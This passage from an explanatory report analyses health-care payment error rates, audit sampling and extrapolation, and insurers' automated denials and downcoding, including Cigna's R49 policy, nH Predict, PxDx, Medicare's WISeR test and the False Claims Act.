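| Medicare Advantage | 5.61% | 5.95% | 6.09% | 6.43% |
| Medicare drug benefit | 3.70% | 3.91% | 4.00% | 4.23% |
| Medicaid | 5.09% | 5.29% | 6.12% | 8.99% |

All three programmes missed their targets, even though the targets allowed error rates to rise. For Medicare Advantage, the permitted rise was 0.34 percentage points in both years, which looks like a margin for sampling error. HHS attributes the Medicaid increase to the end of pandemic rules that had suspended some eligibility checks. Even so, a target of 8.99 percent makes sense only if the aim is to stay below 10 percent.

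### Why most of the errors are missing documents

CMS contractors measure the Medicaid improper payment rate by reviewing a sample of claims from 17 states each year, according to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *CMS Quietly Releases Medicaid State Improper Payment Rates for 2025* (2026). The national figure therefore combines three years of reviews. Traditional Medicare uses a separate programme, Comprehensive Error Rate Testing, in which reviewers ask providers for the records behind a random sample of claims.

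The reviewers add the dollars overpaid and underpaid, then divide by the total dollars in the sample. In simplified form, if claims worth $1 million contain $65,500 in improper payments, the rate is 6.55 percent, and Medicare applies that rate to all its payments. This is the gross dollar measure from the example of the ten emergency claims, so undercoding adds to the rate.

For most improper payments, the documents were insufficient for the reviewer to tell whether the payment was right. In Medicaid, these cases made up 77 percent of the improper total in fiscal 2025. One reason is that an emergency visit billed one level too high adds only $48.77 to the improper total, whereas a visit with no usable record can add the full $118.24, even if the physician did everything the code describes. Other improper payments go to the right recipient in the right amount, but the process broke a rule.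 These made up about 43 percent of improper payments in the subsidies for insurance bought through the federal exchange.

Medicare's published error rate is therefore a poor guide to how often codes are wrong, because it counts correct codes as errors when the paperwork is bad and misses wrong codes that have good paperwork. An ambient scribe that produced a complete note for every visit could lower the rate without correcting any codes.

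Changing how the error rate is calculated can move it as much as a change in behaviour does. CMS's *Medicare and Medicaid Integrity Programs for Fiscal Year (FY) 2024* (2025) shows the Medicare Advantage rate rising from 6.78 percent in 2020 to 10.28 percent in 2021, above the legal limit, and then falling to 5.42 percent in 2022. In 2021 CMS stopped dividing by payments that a diagnosis error could not have affected, which raised the rate. In 2022 it stopped counting diagnoses it found in patients' records but insurers had never submitted, which helped to lower the rate. CMS had reasons for both changes and warns against comparing the years. But the second change removed undercoding from the count, so the rate is now a poor measure of what insurers fail to report.

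### The break-even rule in the law

The 2019 Act also contains a version of Deming's inspection rule. The CFO Council's *Optimizing Payment Integrity Activities* (2021), a guide from the government's finance chiefs, quotes the Act on the point where further spending on prevention would "cost more than the amount those expenditures would save". The guide helps agencies work out a "tolerable" rate, which senior managers set. This rate includes errors that the agency cannot prevent and those that would cost too much to prevent.

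Suppose an agency spends $10 million more on reviewing claims and prevents $25 million in improper payments. Another $10 million prevents $12 million, and a third $10 million prevents $7 million. The agency should stop after the second, because the third costs more than it saves, and the errors that remain are tolerable. This calculation counts only the government's money, so it leaves out losses to patients, such as one who owes 20 percent of an inflated fee.

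Under the guide, managers should also look beyond the financial calculation and consider how a new check would affect the programme's purpose and the people it serves, since a strict document rule can cut off people who are entitled to benefits. An agency may therefore accept more errors than the financial break-even point allows, to spare the public the burden of checking. The guide is optional, and it requires the agency to show with evidence that it should tolerate an error.

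The rule is still in force. OMB (2026), the White House budget office, rewrote its circular on internal controls in March but kept the appendix that defines the tolerable rate, and wrote that responses to risk "should be cost-beneficial". Applying the rule requires estimates of what each kind of error costs. In November 2026, GAO reported in *Medicare* that CMS's process for managing weaknesses in the programme does not assess how likely fraud risks are or how much damage they could do. Without those estimates, CMS can compare its rate with 10 percent but can't show that the remaining fraud is too expensive to prevent.

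### The 5 percent trigger for companies that settled

Inspector General Janet Rehnquist announced the 5 percent trigger in November 2001, after companies with corporate integrity agreements had complained about the cost of their reviews. Relias Media's *HHS IG unveils new CIA claims review procedures* quotes Arthur Di Dio, a health care lawyer who considered the change a response to those complaints but thought 5 percent was strict. He said that getting claims right 95 percent of the time "is no easy task for any provider".

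HHS OIG's *Summary of New CIA Claims Review Procedures* (2001) required a second sample if the first 50 claims reached the trigger. The second sample had to be large enough to estimate the overpayment to within 25 percent with 90 percent confidence.

The larger sample is expensive because rare errors are hard to measure. If every error overpays by the same amount and a share p of claims is wrong, the required number of claims is about

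n = (1.645 / 0.25)² × (1 − p) / p

where 1.645 is the statistical multiplier for 90 percent confidence. A provider with 30 percent of its claims wrong needs a sample of about 100. A provider with 5 percent wrong needs about 820. At $30 per review, that is roughly $25,000, compared with $1,500 for the first 50 claims. The full audit was therefore most expensive for the providers with the fewest errors, and the two-step design spared most of them. Audit cost explains why a trigger existed, but the choice of 5 percent seems to follow the industry's 95 percent convention.

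A sample of 50 claims is too small to tell a good provider from a mediocre one. If errors are measured by the share of claims rather than dollars, a provider stays below 5 percent with two errors or fewer.

| True share of claims wrong | Chance of two or fewer errors in 50 |
|---|---|
| 2% | 92% |
| 4% | 68% |
| 8% | 23% |
| 12% | 5% |

A provider with a true error rate of 8 percent had a 23 percent chance of avoiding the larger audit, while a provider with a rate of 4 percent, which was within the limit, had a 32 percent chance of having to pay for one. If the first sample had been 200 claims, the provider with the 8 percent rate would have avoided the larger audit only about 4 percent of the time.

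The real trigger counted net dollars, which made it more lenient for small errors. Suppose an audit samples 50 emergency visits that a physician group billed as 99284, and some should have been billed as the lower-paying 99283. Six wrong visits would be 12 percent of the claims but only 4.95 percent of the money, just under the trigger. A group that overcoded 8 percent of its visits this way would pass about 90 percent of the time.

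The inspector general's office later dropped the trigger, 5 percent of dollars, from its agreements with companies that had a record of alleged fraud. *Corporate Integrity Agreement Developments*, a set of slides by Caucci, a lawyer in that office, lists the removal of both the first sample and the error threshold. Under the newer agreements a reviewer checks one sample, and if even one claim was overpaid, the reviewer must look for the weakness in the billing system that caused it. The review must also estimate the overpayment across all the provider's claims, and the provider must consider whether it has to repay that larger sum. The office may direct the review at the types of claim it considers riskiest.

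### When a contractor may charge for claims it never read

Extrapolating from a small sample can greatly increase the amount a medical group must repay. Suppose a contractor checks 100 of a group's 10,000 emergency visits and finds that 40 were billed one level too high. Without extrapolation, the group repays $1,951. If the contractor applies the average error to all 10,000 visits, the estimate is about $195,000. To allow for sampling error, Medicare's contractors normally demand the lower end of a 90 percent confidence range, here about $164,000.

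Extrapolation changes the break-even calculation for overcoding, which repayment alone could not make unprofitable. An audited provider must repay nearly all of its overpayments, although an unaudited provider still keeps them.

Federal law allows Medicare's contractors to extrapolate from a sample of claims only if they find a sustained or high level of payment error, or if educating the provider has failed to correct the errors. Under Medicare's *Program Integrity Manual*, the rulebook for contractors, an error rate of 50 percent or more in an earlier review counts as high. Other evidence, such as a history of breaking the rules, can justify extrapolation even when the rate is below 50 percent. The restriction does not apply to the inspector general's auditors, who extrapolate at lower rates.

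Under a programme called Targeted Probe and Educate, a contractor checks 20 to 40 of a provider's claims, explains the mistakes and checks again, for up to three rounds. The contractor stops when the error rate falls below a limit, which many contractors set at around 15 percent. A provider with errors in one of every eight claims could therefore pass the review while falling well short of the industry's own 95 percent accuracy target.

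The 15 percent limit makes sense as a way to ration reviewers' time, since they recover more from a provider with half its claims wrong than from one with few errors. The 50 percent rule is meant to prevent harm to the provider, rather than to the payer or the patient. It protects providers from a large repayment demand based on a few dozen claims, some of which the auditor may have judged wrongly.

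### Diagnosis audits of Medicare Advantage insurers

Medicare Advantage has its own audits because the government pays insurers according to their members' diagnoses. In a risk adjustment data validation audit, contractors check whether a sample of members' medical records supports the diagnoses the insurer submitted. These audits have no officially acceptable error rate, because the insurer owes the money for each unsupported diagnosis. Unsupported diagnoses also account for most of the programme's measured improper payments, so its error rate is closer to a measure of overcoding than Medicaid's is.

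Collecting the money is difficult. HHS told the auditors who checked its compliance that it had started hundreds of new audits and issued many findings, but it expects recoveries to remain delayed until insurers' appeals and a lawsuit over the collection process are resolved. In September 2025 a federal judge in Texas struck down the 2023 rule under which CMS planned to extrapolate audit results. In fiscal 2024 the government estimated that it had paid Medicare Advantage plans $19.07 billion improperly. That year CMS counted $2.6 million in savings from diagnosis overpayments that the plans had identified themselves, about one dollar for every $7,300 paid improperly.

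The government collected much more by threatening an insurer's future business. Schulte (2026) reports in *Medicare Advantage Company Pays $342M to Government in Midst of Billing Probe* that Elevance Health paid $342 million in June, after CMS had threatened to bar new members from its plans. An insurer can delay repayment for years by appealing, but it loses revenue as soon as it cannot enrol new members. A ban adds a cost to the break-even calculation that does not depend on auditors finding each wrong diagnosis.

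### What auditing earns

Auditors have a break-even rate too. Medicare's recovery auditors are private contractors that look for improper payments after the fact. They keep a share of the money they correct, but lose the fee if the provider wins on appeal. Suppose the share is 12 percent. For an emergency visit billed one level too high, the auditor earns $5.85. If reading the note costs $3, the auditor profits only when the chance of an error is above 51 percent. Medicare as a whole would gain from the same review at any chance above 6 percent.

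| | Overpayment | Cost of review | Break-even chance of error, auditor | Break-even chance of error, payer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency visit | $48.77 | $3 | 51% | 6% |
| Hospital stay | $5,000 | $30 | 5% | 0.6% |

An auditor paid a share of the money it recovers will therefore concentrate on hospital stays and leave most small overcharges alone, however common they are. Recovery auditors are also supposed to find underpayments. Paying them a fixed fee per review would remove the bias toward expensive claims but would give them less reason to find errors. Medicare is now trying a similar payment arrangement for reviews before treatment. MedPAC describes a model in which companies use AI to screen requests for approval and earn rewards for reducing spending.

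CMS reports that all its work against fraud and improper payments saved Medicare $26.3 billion in fiscal 2024, or $14.60 for each dollar spent. Little of the savings came from checking codes against medical records.

| Source of savings, fiscal 2024 | Savings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Expelling or deactivating providers | $12.4 billion | 47% |
| Making other insurers pay first | $9.8 billion | 37% |
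| Automatic checks on claims | $1.9 billion | 7% |
| Contractors' reviews of claims and approval requests | $0.8 billion | 3% |
| Everything else | $1.5 billion | 6% |

The largest item is an estimate of what expelled providers would have billed if they had stayed. Suppliers suspected of problematic billing for urinary catheters account for $9.3 billion of the total savings, almost all of it money that Medicare expects it would otherwise have paid. Recovery auditors recovered $227.8 million. The contractors that process Medicare's claims recovered $8.8 million by reviewing records after payment and saved $96.1 million by reviewing them before payment.

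An average return of $14.60 does not show what the next dollar spent on audits would bring. If it would bring anything close to that, Medicare is spending far too little on audits by the law's break-even rule, and errors remain because nobody has paid to look for them. If the next dollar would go to reading emergency notes for $48.77 mistakes, the return could be close to nothing. CMS reports the savings from each activity but not its cost, so the published figures don't show which is true. A cheap program that reads notes for the auditor would lower the cost of each review and make small errors worth pursuing.

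### How often the auditors are wrong

Providers can appeal an auditor's findings, and the results show that auditors also make mistakes. *OIG Admits its Own Error Rate*, an ICD10monitor column by John Hall, a physician and lawyer who advises health care organisations, examines the inspector general's follow-up of 12 extrapolated hospital audits. The reviewers had sampled 1,290 claims and found fault with 387 (30 percent).

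In 71 cases, the auditors decided that a patient should not have been an inpatient. Hospitals appealed 44 of these findings and won 14. Hall divides 14 by 71 and calls the result, nearly 20 percent, the auditors' error rate. That figure assumes that every finding the hospitals did not appeal was correct. If those findings were wrong as often as the appealed ones, the rate would be 32 percent, but hospitals presumably appealed their strongest cases, so the true rate is probably between the two. Further appeals to judges could raise the rate. An earlier inspector general's report, from 2012, found that judges overturned 56 percent of the denials that reached them.

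The results were very different for stays in rehabilitation facilities, where hospitals had appealed 172 findings and won only 12 by the time of the follow-up. Auditors can therefore be reliable about one type of claim and unreliable about another, so a single error rate for them would be as misleading as a single rate for coders.

Some overturned findings reflect real disagreement. Specialist coders given the same notes often chose different codes, and whether a patient needed to be an inpatient is also a matter of judgement. But auditors extrapolate from every finding as if it were certain. If a fifth of the findings in the emergency visit example were wrong, about $39,000 of the $195,000 estimate would be money the group had earned. Each visit in the sample also represents 100 visits, so a $48.77 finding adds $4,877 to the estimate. That gives providers a strong reason to contest findings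 they would otherwise ignore, which raises the cost of auditing for both sides.

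## Automated denials and downcoding by insurers

Private insurers also look for errors in providers' bills, and they can act before paying. An insurer can refuse to approve a treatment, deny the claim afterwards, or pay for a cheaper code than the one billed. When an insurer deploys software to make or prepare these decisions, it gains money from mistakes in its own favour, just as a hospital does from overcoding.

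### What a wrongful denial earns the insurer

Suppose an insurer refuses to pay for a service worth A that its policy covers. Let a be the share of such denials that anyone appeals, o the share of appeals that succeed, and k the insurer's cost of handling an appeal. On average the insurer gains

A × (1 − a × o) − a × k

Patients and providers appeal 12 percent of the requests for prior authorisation (approval before treatment) that Medicare Advantage plans deny, and 82 percent of those appeals succeed. The Peterson Health Technology Institute takes these figures from KFF, a health policy research group. Appeals therefore reverse 9.8 percent of denials. The institute also cites an estimate that each round of a request costs the insurer $40 to $50 and the provider $20 to $30. If an appeal costs the insurer $45, wrongly denying a $1,000 service saves it about $896 on average at these rates.

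A provider that overcodes with a 10 percent chance of detection keeps about the same share of the overpayment but risks penalties under the False Claims Act. An insurer that loses an appeal usually pays only what it owed, plus the cost of the appeal. Even if patients appealed every denial and won 82 percent of the time, the insurer would still gain, on average, from wrongful denials worth more than $250.

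Elkan's condition, that a mistake must cost more than a correct answer, therefore fails for insurers too, and by this calculation they would spend least by denying everything. Plans initially deny only about one request in ten, according to the Peterson Health Technology Institute, so costs outside the formula must deter them from denying more. Employers can buy insurance elsewhere, doctors can leave a network, regulators can intervene, and a patient who goes without a cheap treatment may need an expensive one later. None of these costs depends closely on whether a particular denial was wrong.

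Miller, Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *Inside the Company Helping America's Biggest Health Insurers Deny Coverage for Treatments*, describe EviCore, a company that some insurers hire to review requests. EviCore promises insurers $3 in lower spending for every $1 they pay it. In its most lucrative contracts, it takes responsibility for the claims and keeps some or all of what it saves against a set budget. It refused almost 20 percent of requests in Arkansas in full or in part, compared with about 7 percent at Medicare Advantage plans in 2022. EviCore may handle more doubtful requests, so the gap doesn't prove that its refusals were wrong. But a wrongful refusal counts towards the 3-to-1 return as much as a correct one, and the 5-to-1 return that vendors promise hospitals has the same defect.

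### Why 82 percent is not the error rate

The 82 percent figure covers only appealed denials, which probably aren't typical of the rest, so it is not a reliable estimate of how often insurers wrongly deny claims. People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, a lot of money at stake, or a doctor's office with staff to write the letter.

Out of 10,000 denials, people appeal 1,200 and win 984. The appeals give no direct information about the other 8,800.

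| Share of unappealed denials that were wrong (assumed) | Wrong denials in total | Error rate for all denials |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 984 | 9.8% |
| 25% | 3,184 | 31.8% |
| 50% | 5,384 | 53.8% |
| 82% | 8,200 | 82% |

Even the 984 are not all errors by the insurer. A doctor may leave out a test result and send it with the appeal, in which case the first refusal was reasonable given what the insurer had. Conversely, a wrong refusal can stand because the patient missed an appeal deadline. The same problem affected Hall's estimate of how often the inspector general's auditors were wrong, but hospitals had appealed most of those findings, so much less was unknown.

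Measuring the error rate would require an independent clinician to review a random sample of unappealed denials, along with some approvals. An insurer could commission that review at any time, but under the formula above it has no financial reason to, because it would owe a payment for each error found.

### Cigna's automatic cuts to office visits

In 2025 Cigna, one of the largest American insurers, announced a policy called R49 for visits billed at the two highest levels. It covers new patients (99204 and 99205), returning patients (99214 and 99215) and consultations (99244 and 99245). From 1 October, Cigna could lower such a code by one level when "the encounter criteria on the claim does not support" it. The American Medical Association (2025) quoted this wording in a letter asking Cigna to withdraw the policy.

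Under the policy, Cigna first reviews 12 months of claims to identify physicians who bill higher codes than their peers for diagnoses that seldom need complex care. It then lowers individual claims from those physicians if the diagnosis on the claim looks too simple for the billed code. Cantrell (2025), in *Cigna's downcoding policy gets pushback from physician groups*, gives Cigna's own examples of such diagnoses, "earache" and "sore throat". A physician who disagrees has to fax in the medical record.

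Under the coding rules, the final diagnosis doesn't determine the level of a visit, so no program can establish from the claim alone that a code is wrong. A physician may see a patient for a sore throat and spend most of the visit adjusting drugs for diabetes and heart failure. The diagnosis can show at most that a code is probably too high, and the case for reducing the payment depends on how often that guess is right.

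Cigna described the policy as narrow. It told the Texas Medical Association that more than 97 percent of providers would be unaffected, according to Pierce's *Cigna Clarifies Terms, Conditions of Its High-Level E/M Downcoding Policy* (2025). Cantrell reports that Cigna's estimate for all clinicians in its network was almost 99 percent. Becker's *Cigna debuts controversial downcoding policy, on hold for California HMO plans* lists exemptions for babies under one, some transplants and other complex conditions, and behavioural health providers. Cigna would not have made these exemptions if it cared only about the gain per claim.

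R49 also sets an error limit. A physician with at least five lowered claims can ask to leave the programme. Cigna then checks some of the records and grants the request if the physician billed at least 80 percent of the adjusted claims correctly. Each correctly billed claim is one that Cigna lowered by mistake, so Cigna would keep lowering a physician's claims even if 75 percent of its cuts to them were wrong. If it held its cuts to the 95 percent accuracy that the industry expects of coders, it would stop once more than 5 percent proved wrong.

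Gale (2025), in *Cigna Intends to Unilaterally Downcode E/M Claims*, reports critics' suspicion that Cigna expected to save money because busy practices would not appeal every wrong cut. The cost of appealing makes that plausible. Suppose a cut costs the physician $50, about the gap between the two emergency codes, and an appeal costs $25, the middle of the estimate for prior authorisation. The appeal is worth making only if the chance of winning is above 50 percent, and a physician who wins still spends half the recovered money on the appeal.

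### Maryland's order and what followed

The Maryland Insurance Administration's *Consent Order* (2026) describes the state regulator's response to Cigna's R49 policy. After a complaint in August 2025, the regulator asked Cigna about the policy. On 29 September, two days before the policy began, the regulator told Cigna that it was describing downcoding, which Maryland law does not permit. Cigna went ahead, and in December it confirmed that it adjusted codes "based on their internal assessment only" and left physicians to appeal. Cigna had told the Texas doctors that it would review each claim individually, but that could be true even if the review looked only at the claim.

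Maryland law gives an insurer 30 days to pay a claim, refuse all or part of it with a reason, or ask for specific further information. Cigna instead replaced the code and paid the lower price. The regulator did not rule on whether the original codes were right, and the order gives no error rate for the lowered codes. Cigna agreed to pay an $80,000 fine, which it may not recover through its premiums, and to stop lowering codes automatically within 30 days of signing on 25 February 2026. The regulator signed on 13 March.

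Hille and Bazos (2026) report in *Maryland orders Cigna to halt underpaying doctors or give cause* that Cigna also reprocessed every affected Maryland claim back to 1 October. The regulator did not know how many claims were affected. Its investigators looked at the state's five largest health insurers and found that only Cigna was downcoding. Cigna told the reporters that the policy affected about 1 percent of its physicians nationally and that it would continue limited reviews in Maryland within the law.

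In April the Maryland Insurance Administration's *Bulletin 26-9* (2026) reminded all payers in the state that they may not change a code on their own assessment. A payer that doubts a code can ask for the record first, which moves the cost of checking back to the insurer. If reading a record costs $3, requesting it is still worthwhile for most doubtful codes, as it would be for Medicare. If reading costs $25, a $50 cut must have more than a 50 percent chance of being right to be worth attempting, and many cuts would fall short of that.

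In California, the state medical association persuaded regulators to review R49. Cigna held it back from commercial HMO plans and, in November, from fully insured PPO plans. BenefitsPRO (2025) reports that Cigna continued to offer it to employers that pay their own workers' claims, whose plans the federal Labor Department oversees. Cigna expected the pause to be temporary. Anthem Blue Cross of California delayed a similar policy until March 2026, according to Becker's *Anthem Blue Cross of California to halt E/M downcoding until March*.

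The medical association said automatic downcoding was still on hold in May, according to *AB 2431* (2026), an analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations. The bill would require a documented review of clinical information before any cut. State regulators expected to spend about $2.5 million enforcing it in the first year. The committee also reported the insurers' argument that the rise in high-level codes is evidence that upcoding is spreading. GovBuddy, a bill tracker, lists the bill as having passed neither house (*AB 2431*, 2026).

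Other states have also restricted downcoding. An Indiana law signed in March 2026 forbids insurers to lower a code based solely on the diagnosis or solely on an automated tool, according to the American Medical Association's *State Advocacy Update* (2026). Illinois banned automatic downcoding in July, Miletich reports in *Pritzker signs downcoding transparency bill into law*. But in September, Hardy (2026), in *Are payors downcoding your evaluation and management services?*, described more payers adopting automatic downcoding policies and warned that medical practices could lose significant revenue if they did not check their payments.

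### The fine compared with the savings

Nobody has published what R49 saved in Maryland, but a rough range is possible. Cigna covers nearly 358,000 households there. The estimate assumes that each household has two high-level office visits a year, that each cut saves $50, and that the policy ran for six months. Before it described the narrower version, Cigna told the Texas Medical Association that the policy would affect about 3 percent of eligible claims. The table uses that figure and a lower one of 1 percent.

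| Share of high-level visits cut (assumed) | Cuts in six months | Savings in six months | Fine as a share of savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3,580 | $179,000 | 45% |
| 3% | 10,740 | $537,000 | 15% |

If Cigna had kept the savings, the fine would have been a modest cost of doing business. It did not keep them in Maryland, so there the policy lost money. An insurer deciding whether to try such a policy across many states would also consider the states where nobody intervenes. If S is the savings in one state and F the fine, the policy pays as long as the chance of having to refund S and pay F stays below

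S / (S + F)

Regulators would have to catch the policy more than 69 percent of the time in the first row, and more than 87 percent in the second, to make it unprofitable.

Maryland has a stronger remedy, a fine of up to $500 for each arbitrary and capricious violation of its claim-payment rules. The $80,000 came under a different section and equals the maximum fine for 160 claims. With a $500 fine for every $50 cut, the break-even chance would drop to about 9 percent. Some of the cuts in the table may have been correct, though, and Cigna could have made those lawfully after reading the record. Part of the saving may also have gone to employers that fund their own plans.

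The refund also doesn't undo any change in how physicians code. A physician who expects a cut may bill 99213 instead of 99214 from the start, and that claim is not counted among the lowered claims.

Washington state imposed a penalty of similar size for ordinary wrongful denials. It fined Regence BlueShield $100,000, or about $105 a claim, for incorrectly denying 954 claims, according to the Washington Office of the Insurance Commissioner.

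### Two algorithms in court

Lawsuits over two other systems concern denials rather than lowered codes, and the sums per patient are far larger. Neither case has reached a verdict.

The first system, nH Predict, estimates how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital by comparing the patient with about six million others. It belongs to naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought. The lead plaintiff in the suit is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for almost a year of care until he died. This account comes from *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026). Potter is a former Cigna executive who now campaigns against the industry's practices.

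News reports and social media posts often cite a "90% error rate" for nH Predict. Potter explains that this is the plaintiffs' figure for the share of appealed denials that were reversed. The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and we would not know how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong. The 90 percent figure is therefore weak evidence about accuracy. If both figures are right, they are strong evidence about incentives, because more than 99.8 percent of denials stand.

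Internal naviHealth documents, reported by the health news site STAT, set a 2023 goal of keeping patients' stays within 1 percent of the days the algorithm projected. For a 20-day projection, that allowed a difference of a fifth of a day. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. The target measured how closely employees followed the algorithm, but it did not test whether the projections matched what patients needed.

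A prediction that is right on average can still harm many patients if the insurer treats it as a limit. Suppose five patients need 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 days of care. Their average is 20, so an estimate of 20 days for each has no bias. If the insurer stops paying on day 20, two of them lose a total of 15 days of care. The patients who recover early go home early anyway, so only the underestimates affect what the insurer pays, and they all save it money. The plaintiffs have to prove that UnitedHealth used nH Predict this way.

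The surviving claims depend on a contract. UnitedHealthcare's coverage documents promised that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. UnitedHealth asked the court to consider first whether it had used nH Predict "in place of physician medical directors", in a motion quoted in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Amend Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2025). The judge refused to divide the case that way. Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports that in March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over at least some of the documents requested in six of the plaintiffs' seven categories.

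By August the two sides were arguing about how to measure the harm. In *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the plaintiffs defend a measure based on the "price premium" that members paid for insurance that did not deliver what it promised. If the court accepts this, the damages would not depend on who appealed, or even on who was denied care. Appeals make an insurer pay only for the errors that patients contest, while a price-premium award would make it pay for the policy as a whole.

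The second system is Cigna's PxDx, which compares the diagnosis on a claim with the procedures that Cigna accepts for it. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023), in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims*, reported from internal documents and former executives that Cigna's doctors signed off on the resulting denials without opening the patients' files. One former company doctor told them, "We literally click and submit". According to the documents, doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

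At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each. A doctor's signature on each refusal satisfied the promise of medical review on paper, much as the coders' click on "accept" did at the hospital that Solventum described, but such a quick review could not have caught many errors. Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director interviewed for *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024), said that doctors who took longer were unwelcome and that in 2020 her bosses told her to work faster or risk dismissal. In one case, Day noticed that a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation, and correcting the mistake avoided a denial.

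Patients sued Cigna in California, alleging that its policies falsely promised a decision by a medical director. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, Cigna calls the ProPublica article "misleading and inflammatory" and says the plaintiffs misunderstand how and when it uses PxDx. The judge found that three plaintiffs lacked standing on the PxDx claim. The rest of the case continues, as does another case in Connecticut. According to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) from August, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages, and the parties had agreed to question its witnesses only once for both cases.

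There are documents about speed, but no court has decided whether Cigna broke its promises or how many of the refusals were wrong. Becker's *12 payers recently fined by states* reports that California's regulator fined Cigna $500,000 in 2025 for refusing claims as "not medically necessary" without a physician's clinical judgement, but it does not connect the fine to PxDx.

### Medicare's test of prior authorisation

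Traditional Medicare has seldom required approval before treatment. In its 2026 test, called Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR), companies screen requests with AI and earn rewards for reducing spending. The test covers a limited set of services that Medicare considers prone to waste.

Like Medicare's recovery auditors, these companies profit from the savings they find. But a recovery auditor challenges a bill after the patient has received care, so the hospital has a financial reason to appeal. A refusal before treatment may leave the patient without care.

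A company that keeps 15 percent of the spending it prevents for Medicare would earn $676 on average by wrongly refusing a $5,000 procedure, if patients appealed and won as often as they do in Medicare Advantage and the company lost its fee each time they won. It would earn nothing by correctly approving the procedure. To remove the gain from wrong refusals, Medicare would have to charge the company almost $6,900 for each reversed refusal, more than the procedure costs. The 15 percent is an illustration, and appeals may be more common in traditional Medicare. Checking a random sample of refusals would be a cheaper safeguard, because Medicare would find errors even when patients didn't appeal.

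The Peterson Health Technology Institute calls WISeR a closely watched test, but its April report gives no results. Lower spending alone would not show that WISeR worked, since correct and wrongful denials both reduce spending.

### Software on both sides

The institute's main conclusion about prior authorisation is that AI "may reduce the cost for individual organizations" but has not cut the cost of the whole system. This was the view of participants at its January workshop, not a measurement. The institute adds that there is no evidence yet that AI lowers the average cost per claim once the price of the software is included.

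Automation can lower the cost of each round of a request and still raise the total. At the middle of the institute's estimates, one round costs the insurer $45 and the provider $25, or $70 together. If software halves both costs, each round costs $35. If the lower cost also leads to three rounds instead of one, the request costs $105. Both organisations can truthfully report that they halved the cost of a round, but together they spend 50 percent more. "Bots don't get tired of asking questions, so my review queue keeps growing," one provider told the workshop.

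Cheaper appeals could also make insurers more careful. The insurer breaks even on a wrongful cut when the share of cuts that providers appeal reaches

A / (o × A + k)

If 82 percent of appeals succeed and each costs $45 to handle, an insurer loses money on wrongful $50 cuts once more than 58 percent of them are appealed. A physician's office that appeals by hand will rarely reach that share, but software that contests every cut could. For a $1,000 denial the formula gives a share above 100 percent, so the insurer would still gain from wrongful denials even if all of them were appealed.

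The insurer can automate too. If software lowers its cost of handling an appeal from $45 to $5, the break-even share for the $50 cut also rises above 100 percent, so the cut is profitable again even if every physician appeals. Each side's investment therefore offsets some of the other's, and the error limit changes with the cost of handling an appeal, even though the harm to the physician or patient stays the same.

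Some of the waste comes from rules that differ between insurers. More than 5,000 procedure codes need prior authorisation from at least one of four large insurers, but only 3 percent of those need it from all four. Software that writes requests faster doesn't remove these differences. The institute says a more promising design has software check the request against the insurer's policy during the visit. In a pilot at the Cleveland Clinic, the pharmacy benefit company Optum Rx reported 88 percent fewer appeals and 68 percent fewer refusals for missing information. The company measured its own pilot, which covered only drug requests, but the pilot reduced the number of refusals and appeals instead of processing them faster.

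Insurers have also responded to higher coding with across-the-board payment cuts. The institute warns that these can fall on small and rural providers that never bought the software. A clinic whose coding hasn't changed can lose revenue because hospitals elsewhere bill more, and it has no software to help it appeal and recover the money.

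## When a billing error becomes fraud

An insurer that wrongly refuses a claim, or a hospital that overcodes one by mistake, usually risks little more than paying what it owed. The False Claims Act imposes far larger costs when the money is federal and the insurer or hospital knew the claim was false. The Act sets no acceptable error rate. A hospital can violate it by knowingly submitting one false claim, while honest miscoding is not a violation even if it affects a fifth of the hospital's stays.

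### What the government must prove

Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863, after contractors had cheated the government during the Civil War. Under the U.S. Code (2010), anyone who knowingly presents a false claim for federal money, or causes someone else to present one, owes damages and a penalty. Private citizens can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of what it recovers.

In *Universal Health Servs. v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court considered what makes a claim false. A Massachusetts teenager on Medicaid died of a seizure after treatment at a mental health clinic where, according to her family's complaint, only one of the five professionals who saw her was properly licensed. The clinic billed Medicaid with codes for individual and family therapy. The Court held that by using those codes the clinic represented that it had provided specific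 kinds of treatment, and that the claims were misleading because they did not disclose the missing licences.

The falsehood must also be material, meaning that it could influence the payment. The Supreme Court called this requirement demanding, and minor breaches do not meet it. If the government pays a claim in full while knowing about a breach, that is very strong evidence that the breach was not material. Overcoding usually meets the requirement because a higher code raises the payment. In the example of the ten emergency claims, the two wrong diagnosis codes probably would not meet it, since Medicare would have paid the same amount without them.

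In coding cases, knowledge is usually the hardest element to prove. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc* (2023), whistleblowers accused two pharmacy companies of reporting their full retail prices to Medicare and Medicaid as their "usual and customary" prices, although they charged customers less through discount programmes. A lower court ruled for the companies because a reasonable person could have read the phrase their way. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reasoning, holding that knowledge depends on what the defendant itself believed when it submitted the claim.

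The Act covers three states of mind, and the government does not have to prove an intent to defraud.

| State of mind | What the Court says it means | Example in coding |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | The defendant is aware that the claim is false | A manager sees that a note supports 99283 and bills 99284 |
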